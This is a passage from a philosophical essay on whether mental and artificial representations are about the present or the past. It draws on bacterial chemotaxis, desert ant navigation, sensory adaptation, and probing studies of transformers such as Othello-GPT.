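Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay agree that content depends on functions but deny that functions depend on the past. For Schroeder, functions come from regulation, as when the body corrects its temperature. D would represent dogs if the cat's brain regulated D to match the presence of dogs, changing D when it didn't match. For Nanay, a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. He applies this to states that guide action directly, so D would represent a dog in a certain place if carrying information about a dog there would help the cat. An exact duplicate of the cat could meet either condition as soon as it existed.

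Hundertmark argues that both theories face a dilemma because they rely on dispositions, or what something would do under certain conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, even though it would not dissolve if we dropped it in water. We ignore the film because it is not part of the standard conditions for dissolving. But we do take armour into account when we say that a knight wearing it is not vulnerable.

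Similarly, we have to decide which of the cat's circumstances count. If its actual body and surroundings count, a broken leg or a yard without trees could mean that D no longer helps it escape. On Nanay's theory, D would then lose its content, although the cat still seems to see the dog. If we consider standard conditions instead, with healthy legs and a tree nearby, we need to say what makes them standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer refers to the conditions for which selection or design shaped the system, which makes content depend on history again. Schroeder and Nanay could say that standard conditions are the usual ones, but a cat that lives in a pen usually has no tree, and a creature that came into existence a moment ago has no usual conditions.

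### Content from future correction

Buckner agrees that what a state does at present is not enough to fix its content, but he appeals to future learning rather than the past. On his theory, a state represents whatever it would probably come to indicate better if error-correcting learning changed it. The cat's brain associates D with other features of dogs, such as barking, so it predicts barking when the fox triggers D. When that prediction fails, the brain may give less weight to pointed ears and more to other features. If such changes would gradually make D a better detector of dogs, D already means *dog*, and the cat is mistaken about the fox.

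This doesn't require the future to affect the present, because the brain compares its predictions with what it senses now. It needs neither information about where its corrections will lead nor a teacher who already knows what D means. Buckner illustrates the mechanism with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that predicts its own next input, measures the error and adjusts its connections to reduce similar errors. The network has fewer hidden units than inputs, so it cannot memorise everything and has to group patterns that predict the same outcomes. Over time it tends to find stable clusters of features, and in an animal's environment these often correspond to natural kinds such as dogs.

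Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger at the zoo a "big kitty". She couldn't yet reliably tell cats from tigers, but he thinks she already represented cats, because she would learn to make the distinction once she discovered her mistake. A frog that snaps at pellets as well as flies, and would go on doing so forever, lacks this flexible kind of content. Buckner allows that it may have simpler contents that come from evolution or basic conditioning.

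The theory also suggests experiments. In a 2016 study by Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber, ravens first learned to look through a peephole to steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later they hid food themselves while a peephole was open and the researchers played recorded sounds of another raven. They guarded the food as they did when another raven could see them, although no other bird was in sight. Because the ravens could use this new kind of evidence for seeing, Buckner concludes that they represent *seeing* and not just the direction of another bird's gaze, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

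The farm cat example shows a possible weakness in Buckner's theory. Once the cat is up the tree, it may never find out that the fox was harmless, and D might never improve. If we consider only the evidence that the cat is likely to get, D may mean only *dog-like animal*. If we consider the evidence that it could get in better circumstances, we have to say which circumstances count. Buckner also specifies that the error correction must be "properly functioning". If proper functioning depends on past selection, history also plays a role in his theory, although a smaller one.

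Buckner's theory is nevertheless useful for testing the connection between history and present content. Under this theory, the future, rather than the past, fixes content, and D still represents something about the cat's current surroundings.

### Whether training a language model counts

Training adjusts a neural network's connections according to past successes and failures, so it might give the network's states content, as learning does for the cat's. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies this idea to large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. The grounding problem goes back to 1990, when Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find only more symbols. Language models process lists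 of numbers, called vectors, instead of symbols, but a model trained only on text seems equally cut off from the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it refers to. Linking a representation to other words, or to images inside the same system, leaves open what those words or images are about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is still unsolved.

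The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. A system's states must have suitable causal and informational links to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying information about it. Because people write text in response to the world, text can provide these links, much as books connect us to ancient cities we have never seen. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model more helpful and accurate. An internal state meets this condition if it survives fine-tuning because it carries information that helps the model give true answers.

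They are more tentative about training on text prediction alone. The clearest cases are models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game. Such models can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces and affect their predictions. Training could have selected these states because tracking the board helps predict the next move. On this account, cameras and robot bodies are not necessary, nor are they sufficient, since a model that receives images could still represent only patterns of pixels.

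The fine-tuning argument faces the same difficulty as the cat's recruitment. When people rate a model's answers, training rewards the answers they approve of, which are not always true. A state might survive training because it tracks what is true or because it tracks what the raters will accept. "Fine-tuning" covers too many procedures for us to say in general which of these explains a state's survival.

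In a comment on the authors' summary of their argument, Wojciech Kryszak objected that people also tune simple industrial controllers to behave successfully. If tuning is enough for content, then content is very common. Dretske would accept part of this, given his view of the thermostat's metal strip. However, an engineer decides what the strip is for, whereas the people who train a language model decide what counts as a good answer but usually not which internal states will track what. This is some reason to think the resulting content does not depend on human interpretation, even though people set the standard of success.

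Landau and Keren are more cautious about the current evidence. The "Platonic representation hypothesis" claims that as AI models grow, their internal representations become more alike because they approach the structure of a single reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. Landau and Keren reply that even if two models organise their inputs in the same way, this doesn't settle what either model represents, because correlation leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models are more likely to resemble each other by chance, and that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this.

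Landau and Keren do not think that the lack of an evolutionary past rules out content in language models, because Shea's theory lets functions arise through learning. They ask for a more detailed case that identifies which internal states carry content and shows how other parts of the model use them to succeed or fail at a task. The case for board-game models comes closest to this. If training gives these models' internal states content, that content is the position in the current game, not the thousands of games from which the model learned. This argument concerns activations, however, and Skokowski's account of weights requires a separate one.

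## Perceptual and navigational states that add up past inputs

The cat's visual state came and went with the animal in front of it. Other states last longer and combine what comes in now with what came in before. A simple example is a leaky integrator, a unit that loses part of its old value at each step and gains part of the new input. Suppose its new state is half its old state plus half the current input, starting from 0:

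*s*ₙ = ½*s*ₙ₋₁ + ½*x*ₙ.

| Inputs | State after each input |
|---|---|
| 8, 0, 4 | 4, 2, 3 |
| 0, 4, 4 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 2 |

All three sequences end with an input of 4, but the first two leave the unit at 3 and the last leaves it at 2. The final state therefore carries information about earlier inputs that the current input does not. It doesn't preserve them exactly, because both 8, 0, 4 and 0, 4, 4 produce a state of 3. The latest input contributes half its value to the state, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth, so an 8 has the same effect as a 4 one step later.

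How much of the past a state preserves depends on the inputs as well as the rule. If every input is 0 or 1, the same unit preserves the whole sequence. For example, inputs of 1, 1, 0 leave it at 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, where the digits after the point are the inputs in reverse order. A real neuron could not do this for long, because random fluctuations would soon obscure the later digits.

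### Comparing histories that end alike

In the same-state test, we compare histories that lead to the same present condition to find out whether a state retains anything of the past. If the histories leave the system in different states, the state retains something beyond that condition; otherwise, it does not distinguish those histories. The three sequences above are an example, with the current input as the present condition.

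Information theory turns the test into a measurement. Let *S* be the state, *X* the sequence of inputs so far and *C* the present condition. The information that the state retains about the past is

*I*(*S*; *X* | *C*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *x*, *c*) log₂ [*p*(*s*, *x* | *c*) / (*p*(*s* | *c*) *p*(*x* | *c*))].

This is the average number of bits that the state adds for someone who already knows the present condition. If the three sequences are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 1.58 bits. The integrator's state provides about 0.92 of those bits, and a unit that only copied the current input would provide none.

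Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, ask how much of its past a robot needs to retain. They start with a robot that has a perfect memory, whose state after *k* steps is its complete history:

*η*ₖ = (*η*₀, *y*₁, *u*₁, *y*₂, *u*₂, …, *u*ₖ₋₁, *y*ₖ).

Here *η*₀ is whatever information the robot starts with, each *y* is a sensor reading and each *u* is an action. The set of all such histories is the history information space. Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022) explain in *The Limits of Learning and Planning* that the word "information" here comes from John von Neumann's work on games with hidden information, not from the theory that measures information in bits.

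The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so a practical robot has to group histories and keep only a label for the group. The labels are sufficient if the current label, the next action and the next reading always determine the next label. The leaky integrator meets this condition, since it needs only its old state and the new input. An average of the last two inputs fails it because different histories can give the same average but require different updates. For example, the average is 2 after inputs of 0 and then 4, and also after 4 and then 0. If the next input is 4, the average becomes 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so a robot that kept only the average could not compute the next one.

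One of their examples shows how the task determines what a system has to store. Red and green gates divide a ring-shaped track into regions, each with a red gate at one end and a green gate at the other. A robot that keeps going in one direction crosses the colours alternately, while a robot that turns back crosses the same colour twice in a row. An observer who sees only the colours has to report whether the robot has ever turned back. A yes-or-no record isn't enough, because the observer needs the last colour to interpret the next one. The smallest sufficient summary has four states: no gates yet, no reversal with red last, no reversal with green last, and at least one reversal. But a robot that only has to keep going round needs just two states once it has started, because each gate it crosses should be the opposite colour to the last.

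The observer's state "at least one reversal" is plausibly about the past, since it is correct only if the robot did turn back. Many different histories would produce this same state, so a state can be about the past without preserving it exactly. The robot's two states also depend on past readings, but their correctness depends on which gate the robot is to cross next.

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, propose a measure of representation itself. Their *R* is the information that internal states share with the environment beyond what the sensors currently reveal:

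*R* = *I*(environment; internal states | sensors).

They want to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose internal state when it takes a picture depends entirely on its sensor.

To test the measure, they evolved small networks that controlled a simulated agent at the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid. Blocks fell diagonally, and the agent had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Its four sensors had a gap in the middle, so a single reading was often ambiguous and the agent had to combine readings from at least two moments. Over 10,000 generations, both *R* and the agents' success rose on average. At the end, logic-gate networks with a higher *R* tended to do better, but the more conventional neural networks showed no such correlation.

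Marstaller and colleagues also asked whether the internal states represented the present environment or a past one. The states shared more information with the environment of one step earlier than with the present environment, and more still with that of two steps earlier. They shared less with the environment of three steps earlier than with that of two.

This doesn't show that the states were about the past. *R* leaves out whatever the current sensors reveal, and sensors usually reveal more about the present than about two steps ago, so the comparison favours the past. The block's past position was also useful to the agent only for working out where the block would land. *R* also doesn't require that anything use the information. A camera in a closed bag may hold a picture of the room, which gives information about the room that its dark sensor doesn't. Its *R* is above zero, though nothing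 in the camera acts on the picture.

The same-state test has a similar limit, since it shows what a state retains but not what its consumer uses it for. Suppose a leaky integrator is at 3. If its inputs are noisy thermometer readings and it controls a heater, the 3 is best understood as an estimate of the temperature now. If its inputs are hours of use and a mechanic reads it to judge how hard a machine has been working lately, the 3 is about the past. The test gives the same result in both cases.

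### Temporal comparison in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. It cannot steer towards food, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so runs towards higher concentrations last longer. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

A bacterium could detect a rise in concentration much more easily by comparing concentrations over time than by comparing them at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a gentle gradient, the concentrations at the two ends differ by only one part in 10,000. At low concentrations there might be about 60 molecules near each end, and random variation of about eight molecules would hide that difference. A bacterium that swam for a minute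 would cover about a thousand times its own length, and the concentrations at the start and end of the swim would differ by about one part in ten.

They tested this idea on a related species, *Salmonella typhimurium*, with a device that changed the concentration of serine, an attractant, around the cells in about a fifth of a second. The new concentration was uniform, so the cells had no spatial gradient to detect. Cells that went from no serine to 0.76 millimolar swam unusually smoothly, and for some increases the effect lasted as long as five minutes. Cells that went from 1 to 0.24 millimolar tumbled frequently, but swam normally again within 12 seconds. In a blind trial, two observers correctly identified whether the concentration had risen, fallen or stayed the same in all 15 cases.

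This was in effect a same-state test. Cells kept at a constant concentration swam normally whether it was 0, 0.01 or 1 millimolar, so the present concentration couldn't explain the unusual behaviour. Something inside the cells must have retained a trace of the earlier concentration.

*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986), by Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg, reports how far back this memory goes in *E. coli*. They exposed tethered cells to pulses, steps and gradual changes in concentration. The cells gave positive weight to the concentration over the past second and negative weight to the concentration over the three seconds before that, so they responded roughly to the average over the latest second minus the average over the previous three.

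| Concentration in each of four seconds | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Fewer tumbles |
| 2, 2, 2, 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Fewer tumbles |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | No change |
| 7, 6, 5, 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | More tumbles |

The present concentration is 4 in every row. As with the leaky integrator, the state carries some information about the past, but it is the same after a steady rise as after a sudden one.

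The comparison works because two processes in the cell run at different speeds.

1. An attractant binds to receptors on the cell and quickly reduces the activity of an enzyme called CheA, whose signal makes the cell tumble.
2. Two other enzymes, CheR and CheB, slowly add or remove methyl groups on the receptors.
3. This gradually returns CheA to its normal activity, even if the attractant is still there.

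In the meantime, the number of methyl groups still reflects the earlier concentration, while the binding reflects the present one. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* therefore identifies methylation as the cell's short-term memory. Segall, Block and Berg's results support this. Mutant cells without working methylation responded to the past second much as normal cells did, but did not compare it with the seconds before.

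Estimates of how long the memory lasts vary with the conditions. *Bacterial chemotaxis considering memory effects* (Mayo and Soto, 2025) gives a timescale of tens of seconds, while *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured adaptation time of about 7.4 seconds at one concentration of the attractant aspartate.

Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013), in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, describe the system as a "derivative sensor", because it responds to changes and eventually ignores a constant background. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* models this with a weight for the concentration *t* seconds ago:

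*K*(*t*) = *A*(1/*τ* − *t*/*τ*²)e^(−*t*/*τ*), with *A* < 0,

where *τ* sets the length of the memory. The weights for recent and earlier concentrations have opposite signs and cancel exactly over the whole past. A constant concentration therefore has no effect on the tumbling rate, while a recent increase lowers it.

Mattingly and colleagues argue that the signal that matters for the cell's behaviour is the current rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration,

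*s*(*t*) = d/d*t* log *c*(*t*).

The past is useful to the cell only for estimating this rate. In a gradient about a centimetre long, a typical cell's CheA activity was measured to provide only around 0.01 bits per second of information about *s* beyond what its earlier activity provided. In very shallow gradients, the cell gets at most about 1.4% of the information that a perfect counter of arriving molecules would get, mostly because of noise inside the cell.

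Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, compare the information a cell's state carries about past inputs with the information it carries about a later input. A cell that maximises information about the past does not generally maximise information about the future, because some details of the past do not help with prediction. If a signal's future depends only on its present value, the best predictor copies the latest input. But a swimming cell tends to keep going in the same direction for a while, so a recent change in concentration helps to predict the next change. Noise makes a comparison over too short a time unreliable. Tjalma and colleagues conclude that *E. coli*'s response is well suited to predicting changes in shallow gradients.

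CheA's activity therefore carries information about the concentration a few seconds ago, the current change and the upcoming change. We cannot determine from the amount of information which of these it represents, if it represents anything. If content depends on usefulness, as Millikan and Shea hold, the current or upcoming change is the better candidate, because a longer run benefits the cell if the concentration continues to rise, whatever it was four seconds ago.

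The methylation level is a better candidate for a state that represents the past. The comparison goes wrong if this level does not match the recent concentration, so the rest of the system seems to use it as a record of that concentration. We could also say that methylation represents nothing and merely adjusts the receptors' sensitivity, as a pupil adjusts to light. On either reading, a system whose output is about the present could have a part that represents the recent past.

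### Adaptation in flies and in human skin

Neurons adapt to their recent inputs as well. H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system, responds to horizontal motion across a large part of the visual field. In *Efficiency and ambiguity in an adaptive neural code* (2001), Adrienne Fairhall and colleagues showed flies a pattern that moved with a randomly varying velocity, and changed how large the variations were. H1 adjusted to the range of recent velocities, so its response depended on how large a velocity was relative to that range.

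If this adjustment were complete, H1 would fire in the same way at 10 degrees per second, when velocities typically varied by 5, as at 40 degrees per second, when they typically varied by 20, because both velocities are twice the typical variation. The adjustment makes good use of a limited range of firing rates, but it also makes the firing ambiguous, since the momentary response alone would not be enough to tell which velocity had caused it.

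Fairhall and colleagues found that adaptation happens on several timescales, from tens of milliseconds to minutes. The fast part rescales the response to individual velocities, but the overall firing rate and the intervals between spikes still carry information about how much the velocities have been varying. That information could resolve the ambiguity, though the recordings don't show whether the rest of the fly's brain uses it.

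H1's response to the current velocity depends on recent velocities, so H1 retains something of the past, but that doesn't make the response about the past. If the fly uses H1 to correct unwanted turns, it needs to track how it is turning now, and the recent range of velocities only sets the scale on which H1 measures the current velocity.

In *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996), the philosopher Kathleen Akins used another adapting system, the temperature receptors in human skin, to question whether sensory states report properties of the world at all. She opposed a traditional view that a good sensor gives the same signal whenever the same condition holds, preserves the relations between conditions and adds nothing of its own.

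Temperature receptors do not fit this picture. Warmth and cold have separate receptors, in proportions that vary across the body. Both kinds respond strongly to a change in temperature, and then their response weakens. If you put one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then move both to the same bowl of lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. Some cold receptors also respond to temperatures high enough to damage the skin.

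Akins called such systems "narcissistic" because they are organised around what a temperature means for the body. Skin that is heating up quickly may soon burn, even if its present temperature is safe. A strong response to rapid warming is therefore useful, although it is a poor measure of the skin's present temperature.

The example of the hands in the bowl shows that the receptors are still affected by the water each hand was in before. But the feeling of warmth in the first hand need not represent the cold water it has just left. It could represent how fast the skin is warming now, or how close the skin is to being harmed. These are also present conditions, so Akins's examples count against the view that the feeling simply represents temperature, but not against indicator content in general.

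Her argument does make it harder to say which condition a receptor indicates. Its firing probably covaries better with some combination of temperature, rate of change and body part than with temperature alone. But choosing whatever combination fits the firing best would bring back the disjunction problem. Akins also raised the possibility that a signal could guide behaviour well without being about any one property. If so, looking for the right combination would be a mistake.

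### The way home for a desert ant

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for dead insects on the salt pans of North Africa. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, an ant may travel as far as 1,200 metres on a single trip. Its outward path winds, but after finding food it runs almost straight back to the nest, even without landmarks or a scent trail.

It does this by path integration, which Wahl, Pfeffer and Wittlinger (2015), in *Walking and running in the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis*, describe as an approximate form of dead reckoning. The ant combines the direction and length of each part of its walk into a home vector, which gives the direction and distance of the nest from its current position. It gets the directions mainly from the sun and the polarisation of light in the sky. If the ant walks a distance *d*ᵢ in direction *θ*ᵢ on each segment, with angles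 measured anticlockwise from east, the home vector is

**h** = −(Σ *d*ᵢ cos *θ*ᵢ, Σ *d*ᵢ sin *θ*ᵢ).

An ant that walks four metres east and then three metres north has a home vector of (−4, −3), so its nest is five metres away, roughly to the south-west. An ant that walks three metres north and then four metres east has the same vector. Unlike the leaky integrator, the home vector has to give early segments the same weight as recent ones, because the first metre of the walk affects the ant's position relative to the nest as much as the last metre does.

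Here the result of the same-state test depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed what the ant can currently sense, two ants on the same featureless ground can have very different home vectors, so the state retains a lot about the past. If we hold fixed the nest's position relative to the ant, ants that arrived by different routes should have the same vector, apart from errors. The state retains only the facts about the journey that determine where the nest is.

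An ant that crosses hills walks farther than the horizontal distance it covers. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that ants still find their way home accurately after crossing a series of hills, so their home vectors seem to depend on horizontal distance rather than the total distance walked.

Researchers long disagreed about how ants measure distance. *Walking on inclines* explains that ants cannot be measuring it by energy use, because they still judge distance correctly when carrying food home. In judging distance, ants also ignore what they see passing on either side and make little use of what they see passing beneath them. In *The Ant Odometer* (2006), Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether ants use something like a step counter.

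1. Ants walked along a straight channel from their nest to a feeder 10 metres away.
2. The researchers caught them at the feeder and changed the length of their legs. They lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and cut others' legs down to stumps.
3. They put the ants in a parallel channel and recorded where each one stopped running and began to search for the nest.

Ants with normal legs searched at about 10 metres, ants on stilts at about 15, and ants on stumps at about 6. The ants with altered legs had apparently taken roughly the right number of steps, but their steps were now too long or too short. When ants later made both the outward and the return journey on stilts or stumps, both groups searched at about 10 metres.

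According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, the ants have a second way of measuring distance besides the step counter, based on how the image of the ground moves across their eyes. Walking always engages the step counter, so the researchers covered the lower part of the ants' eyes to study how the two methods interact.

An ant's home vector depends on its whole journey, but it plausibly represents where the nest is now. An ant on stilts that has run 10 metres back from the feeder is level with where the nest should be, but its state is that of an ant with a third of the way still to go, so it keeps running. If the state represents the distance to the nest, it is wrong, which explains why the ant runs too far. If it instead represented how many steps the ant had left to match its outward journey, it would be correct, and no error in it would explain the failure. The ants that went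 both ways on altered legs also support the distance reading, since they searched at the same distance after different numbers of steps.

Another possibility is that the state represents how far and in what direction the ant has walked since it left the nest. For an ant that walks everywhere, this is the home vector reversed, so the two contents are correct or incorrect together. But an ant carried from a feeder to unfamiliar ground runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searches for the nest without finding it. Its state is correct as a record of its own walk but wrong as an indication of where the nest is.

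Theories that base content on use favour the view that the home vector represents where the nest is, because the ant's run succeeds only if the nest is there. Neander's theory might favour the view that it represents the walk, because the mechanism responds to steps and skylight and receives nothing from the nest. She could reply that the mechanism responds to them as a means of keeping track of the nest, as she says of the retinal pattern. The nest seems the better answer because it explains what the state is for. One could also treat the home vector as partly an instruction to run a certain way, but the instruction would concern what the ant is about to do, not what it has done.

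If this is right, the home vector has indicator content of an unusual kind. It covaries with the nest's position only because the ant started at the nest and has kept track of its movements since, whereas a thermometer covaries with the temperature because the air is warming it now.

### Purves on percepts and past experience

The neuroscientist Dale Purves gives history a much larger role in perception. He starts from the fact that the image on the retina is ambiguous, since a patch of light could come from a pale surface in shadow or a dark surface in sunlight. In *Understanding vision in wholly empirical terms* (2011), Purves, William Wojtach and Beau Lotto conclude that what we see reflects what similar retinal images have meant for behaviour in the past, and does not represent the actual properties of objects.

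In a familiar illusion, for example, a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than an identical patch does on a light one. Purves explains this by how often different amounts of light occur in each setting. Most patches in dark surroundings are dark, so the grey patch ranks high among those that people have encountered there, but it ranks low among those they have encountered in light surroundings. Suppose it is brighter than 80% of patches in dark surroundings but only 30% of those in light ones. According to Purves, how light the patch looks corresponds to this rank. He and his colleagues estimated such frequencies from images of natural scenes, and used laser scans of scenes in a similar way to explain illusions about length.

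Bayesian theories of vision also give past experience a central role, but they hold that the visual system combines the current image with expectations based on the past to estimate what is there now, such as how much light a surface reflects. On this view, Purves is too quick to conclude that vision fails to represent what is there because images are ambiguous. The estimate may be wrong when the image is ambiguous, but it is still about the surface.

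Purves and his colleagues reply that what people see often differs from the most probable source of the image, and that ranks predict it better. If so, this is evidence against some Bayesian models of vision, but it doesn't settle what percepts are about, since a state can misrepresent a surface in a regular way. Purves explains why percepts are useful by appealing to behaviour that succeeded in the past, but reaching for a cup succeeds only if the cup is where the hand goes. It would be surprising if percepts had guided such behaviour well without corresponding, at least roughly, to where things were at the time.

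Even if Purves has correctly explained what causes the patches to look different, that does not make the percepts about the past. His explanation depends on how often images occurred, not on when or in what order, so very different histories could produce the same percept. The ant also starts a new sum on each trip, whereas the history Purves describes has shaped the visual system's connections through evolution and learning. Those connections change little from one glance to the next.

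## Whether sequence models keep their input history or the condition it implies

An ant's home vector preserves the net result of its outward journey but not the order of the steps. An artificial network that reads a sequence could do something similar. Researchers can test this more directly in a network than in an ant because they can record and change every activation.

The board game Othello gives a simple example. Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Compare two openings:

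- Black C5, White C6, Black D6
- Black D6, White C6, Black C5

In Othello, if Black starts on D4 and E5, the openings C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 lead to the same position. Black has discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, White has discs on C6 and E4, and it is White's turn. The legal moves from here are the same, so a network can predict them without distinguishing the two openings, but its activations may still reflect the different order of the moves in its input.

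Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer has many layers, and each layer computes a list of activations for every item in the sequence, such as a move in a game. The activations for the latest item can draw on those for all earlier items. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress the sequence so far into one state and update it with each new item. A transformer does not have to compress its history this way, because the earlier moves stay available throughout the game. It counts as having discarded the route to a board position if its activations for the latest move do not depend on which route was taken.

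Let *x* be the sequence of moves, *c*(*x*) the resulting board and *a*(*x*) the activations for the latest move. Studies of these networks can then support three different claims:

- **Decoding:** some fairly simple function *g* recovers the board, so *g*(*a*(*x*)) ≈ *c*(*x*).
- **Use:** if we change the activations so that *g* gives a different board, the predictions change to fit that board.
- **Discarding:** *a*(*x*) = *a*(*x*′) whenever *c*(*x*) = *c*(*x*′).

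The same-state test checks whether a model has discarded its input history, which decoding the present condition from its activations doesn't show. Suppose one activation gives the colour of a disc and another gives the move on which a player placed it. A function that reads only the first will recover the colour perfectly, however much the second reveals about the earlier moves.

Training does little to make a network remove such extra information. Baker and colleagues describe an ideal from machine learning in which a state is sufficient (it contains everything in the input that matters for the task) and minimal (it contains nothing else). Training on prediction rewards sufficiency, but it penalizes extra information only if it interferes with the predictions.

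### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the moves, not the rules or the board. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

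They then trained probes, small separate networks that take the activations as input, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes had an error rate of about 1.7% on activations held out from training. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on an untrained Othello-GPT, where the error rate was about 26%. This control matters because even an untrained network's activations carry some information about the moves, and a powerful probe could compute part of the board from it.

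To test whether the network used the information the probe had detected, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and counted missing and extra moves as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the altered board, yet the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the adjustment.

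The impossible boards are good evidence about what the activations represent. No legal game leads to these boards, so the altered activations can't be a correct record of one, but the model's predictions still fit the altered board. This suggests that later layers use part of the activations as a description of the current board. It doesn't show that the model has lost the move history, because the alteration could leave other traces of the original moves in place.

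There is some evidence that the route to a board leaves a trace in the model's internal state. Li and colleagues' probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for a while, but not too long. Two routes to the same board can flip the same disc at different times, so how accurately a probe reads the board probably depends a little on the route.

Li and colleagues' linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT encodes discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time. Because a linear probe does very little computing, this is stronger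 evidence that the network had already computed the board state. The researchers could also change a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which gave an average of 0.10 errors instead of 2.72.

The researchers also found a linear code for the discs that the latest move had flipped. These discs can differ between games that reach the same board, for example when Black makes the same two moves, in separate parts of the board, in the opposite order. When the researchers removed the code for one flipped disc, the model's predictions moved towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The activations therefore retain at least one fact about the route, and it affects the predictions.

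The purpose of this code is unclear. A network could in principle apply the latest flips to the previous board, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as moves to do this throughout a game. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the general problem that each update to a state can push it into a deeper layer, where shallower layers can no longer use it.

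In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may have another way to find them. Altering the board still changed its predictions there, which suggests it uses both. Vakalis (2026) cautions in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* that when a variable is available in several ways, the one whose removal would do the most damage need not be the one the model uses.

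Later studies have mostly added evidence that the board state can be decoded. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for further structure in the linear code by treating squares and colours as separate concepts.

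### Probabilities over hidden states

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but many sequences do not fully determine the condition of the source that produced them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to work out where the source is in its cycle. The belief state is the probability the observer assigns to each possible position.

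After 0, 0, 1, 0, the next digit must be 0. Two 0s in a row can only be a random digit followed by the fixed 0, so the 1 is the fixed 1 and the last 0 is random. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 leads to the same belief state, so different histories can imply the same condition, as they do in Othello.

If *η* is a row of probabilities for the hidden states, the belief state after a new item *x* is

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

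The matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing *x* and moving from each state to each other state, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A good predictor has to keep more information than it needs to predict the next item. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that must be 0 if the first two were 01, whereas it has a three-quarters probability of being 1 if they were 10.

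Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other sources. The first has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They used linear regression to predict the belief states from the 64 activations in the final layer, and the predictions formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs, all the predicted points collapsed to the centre.

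The second source produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the decoded states matched the distances between the true belief states (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched the differences in next-digit predictions (0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers to get this result.

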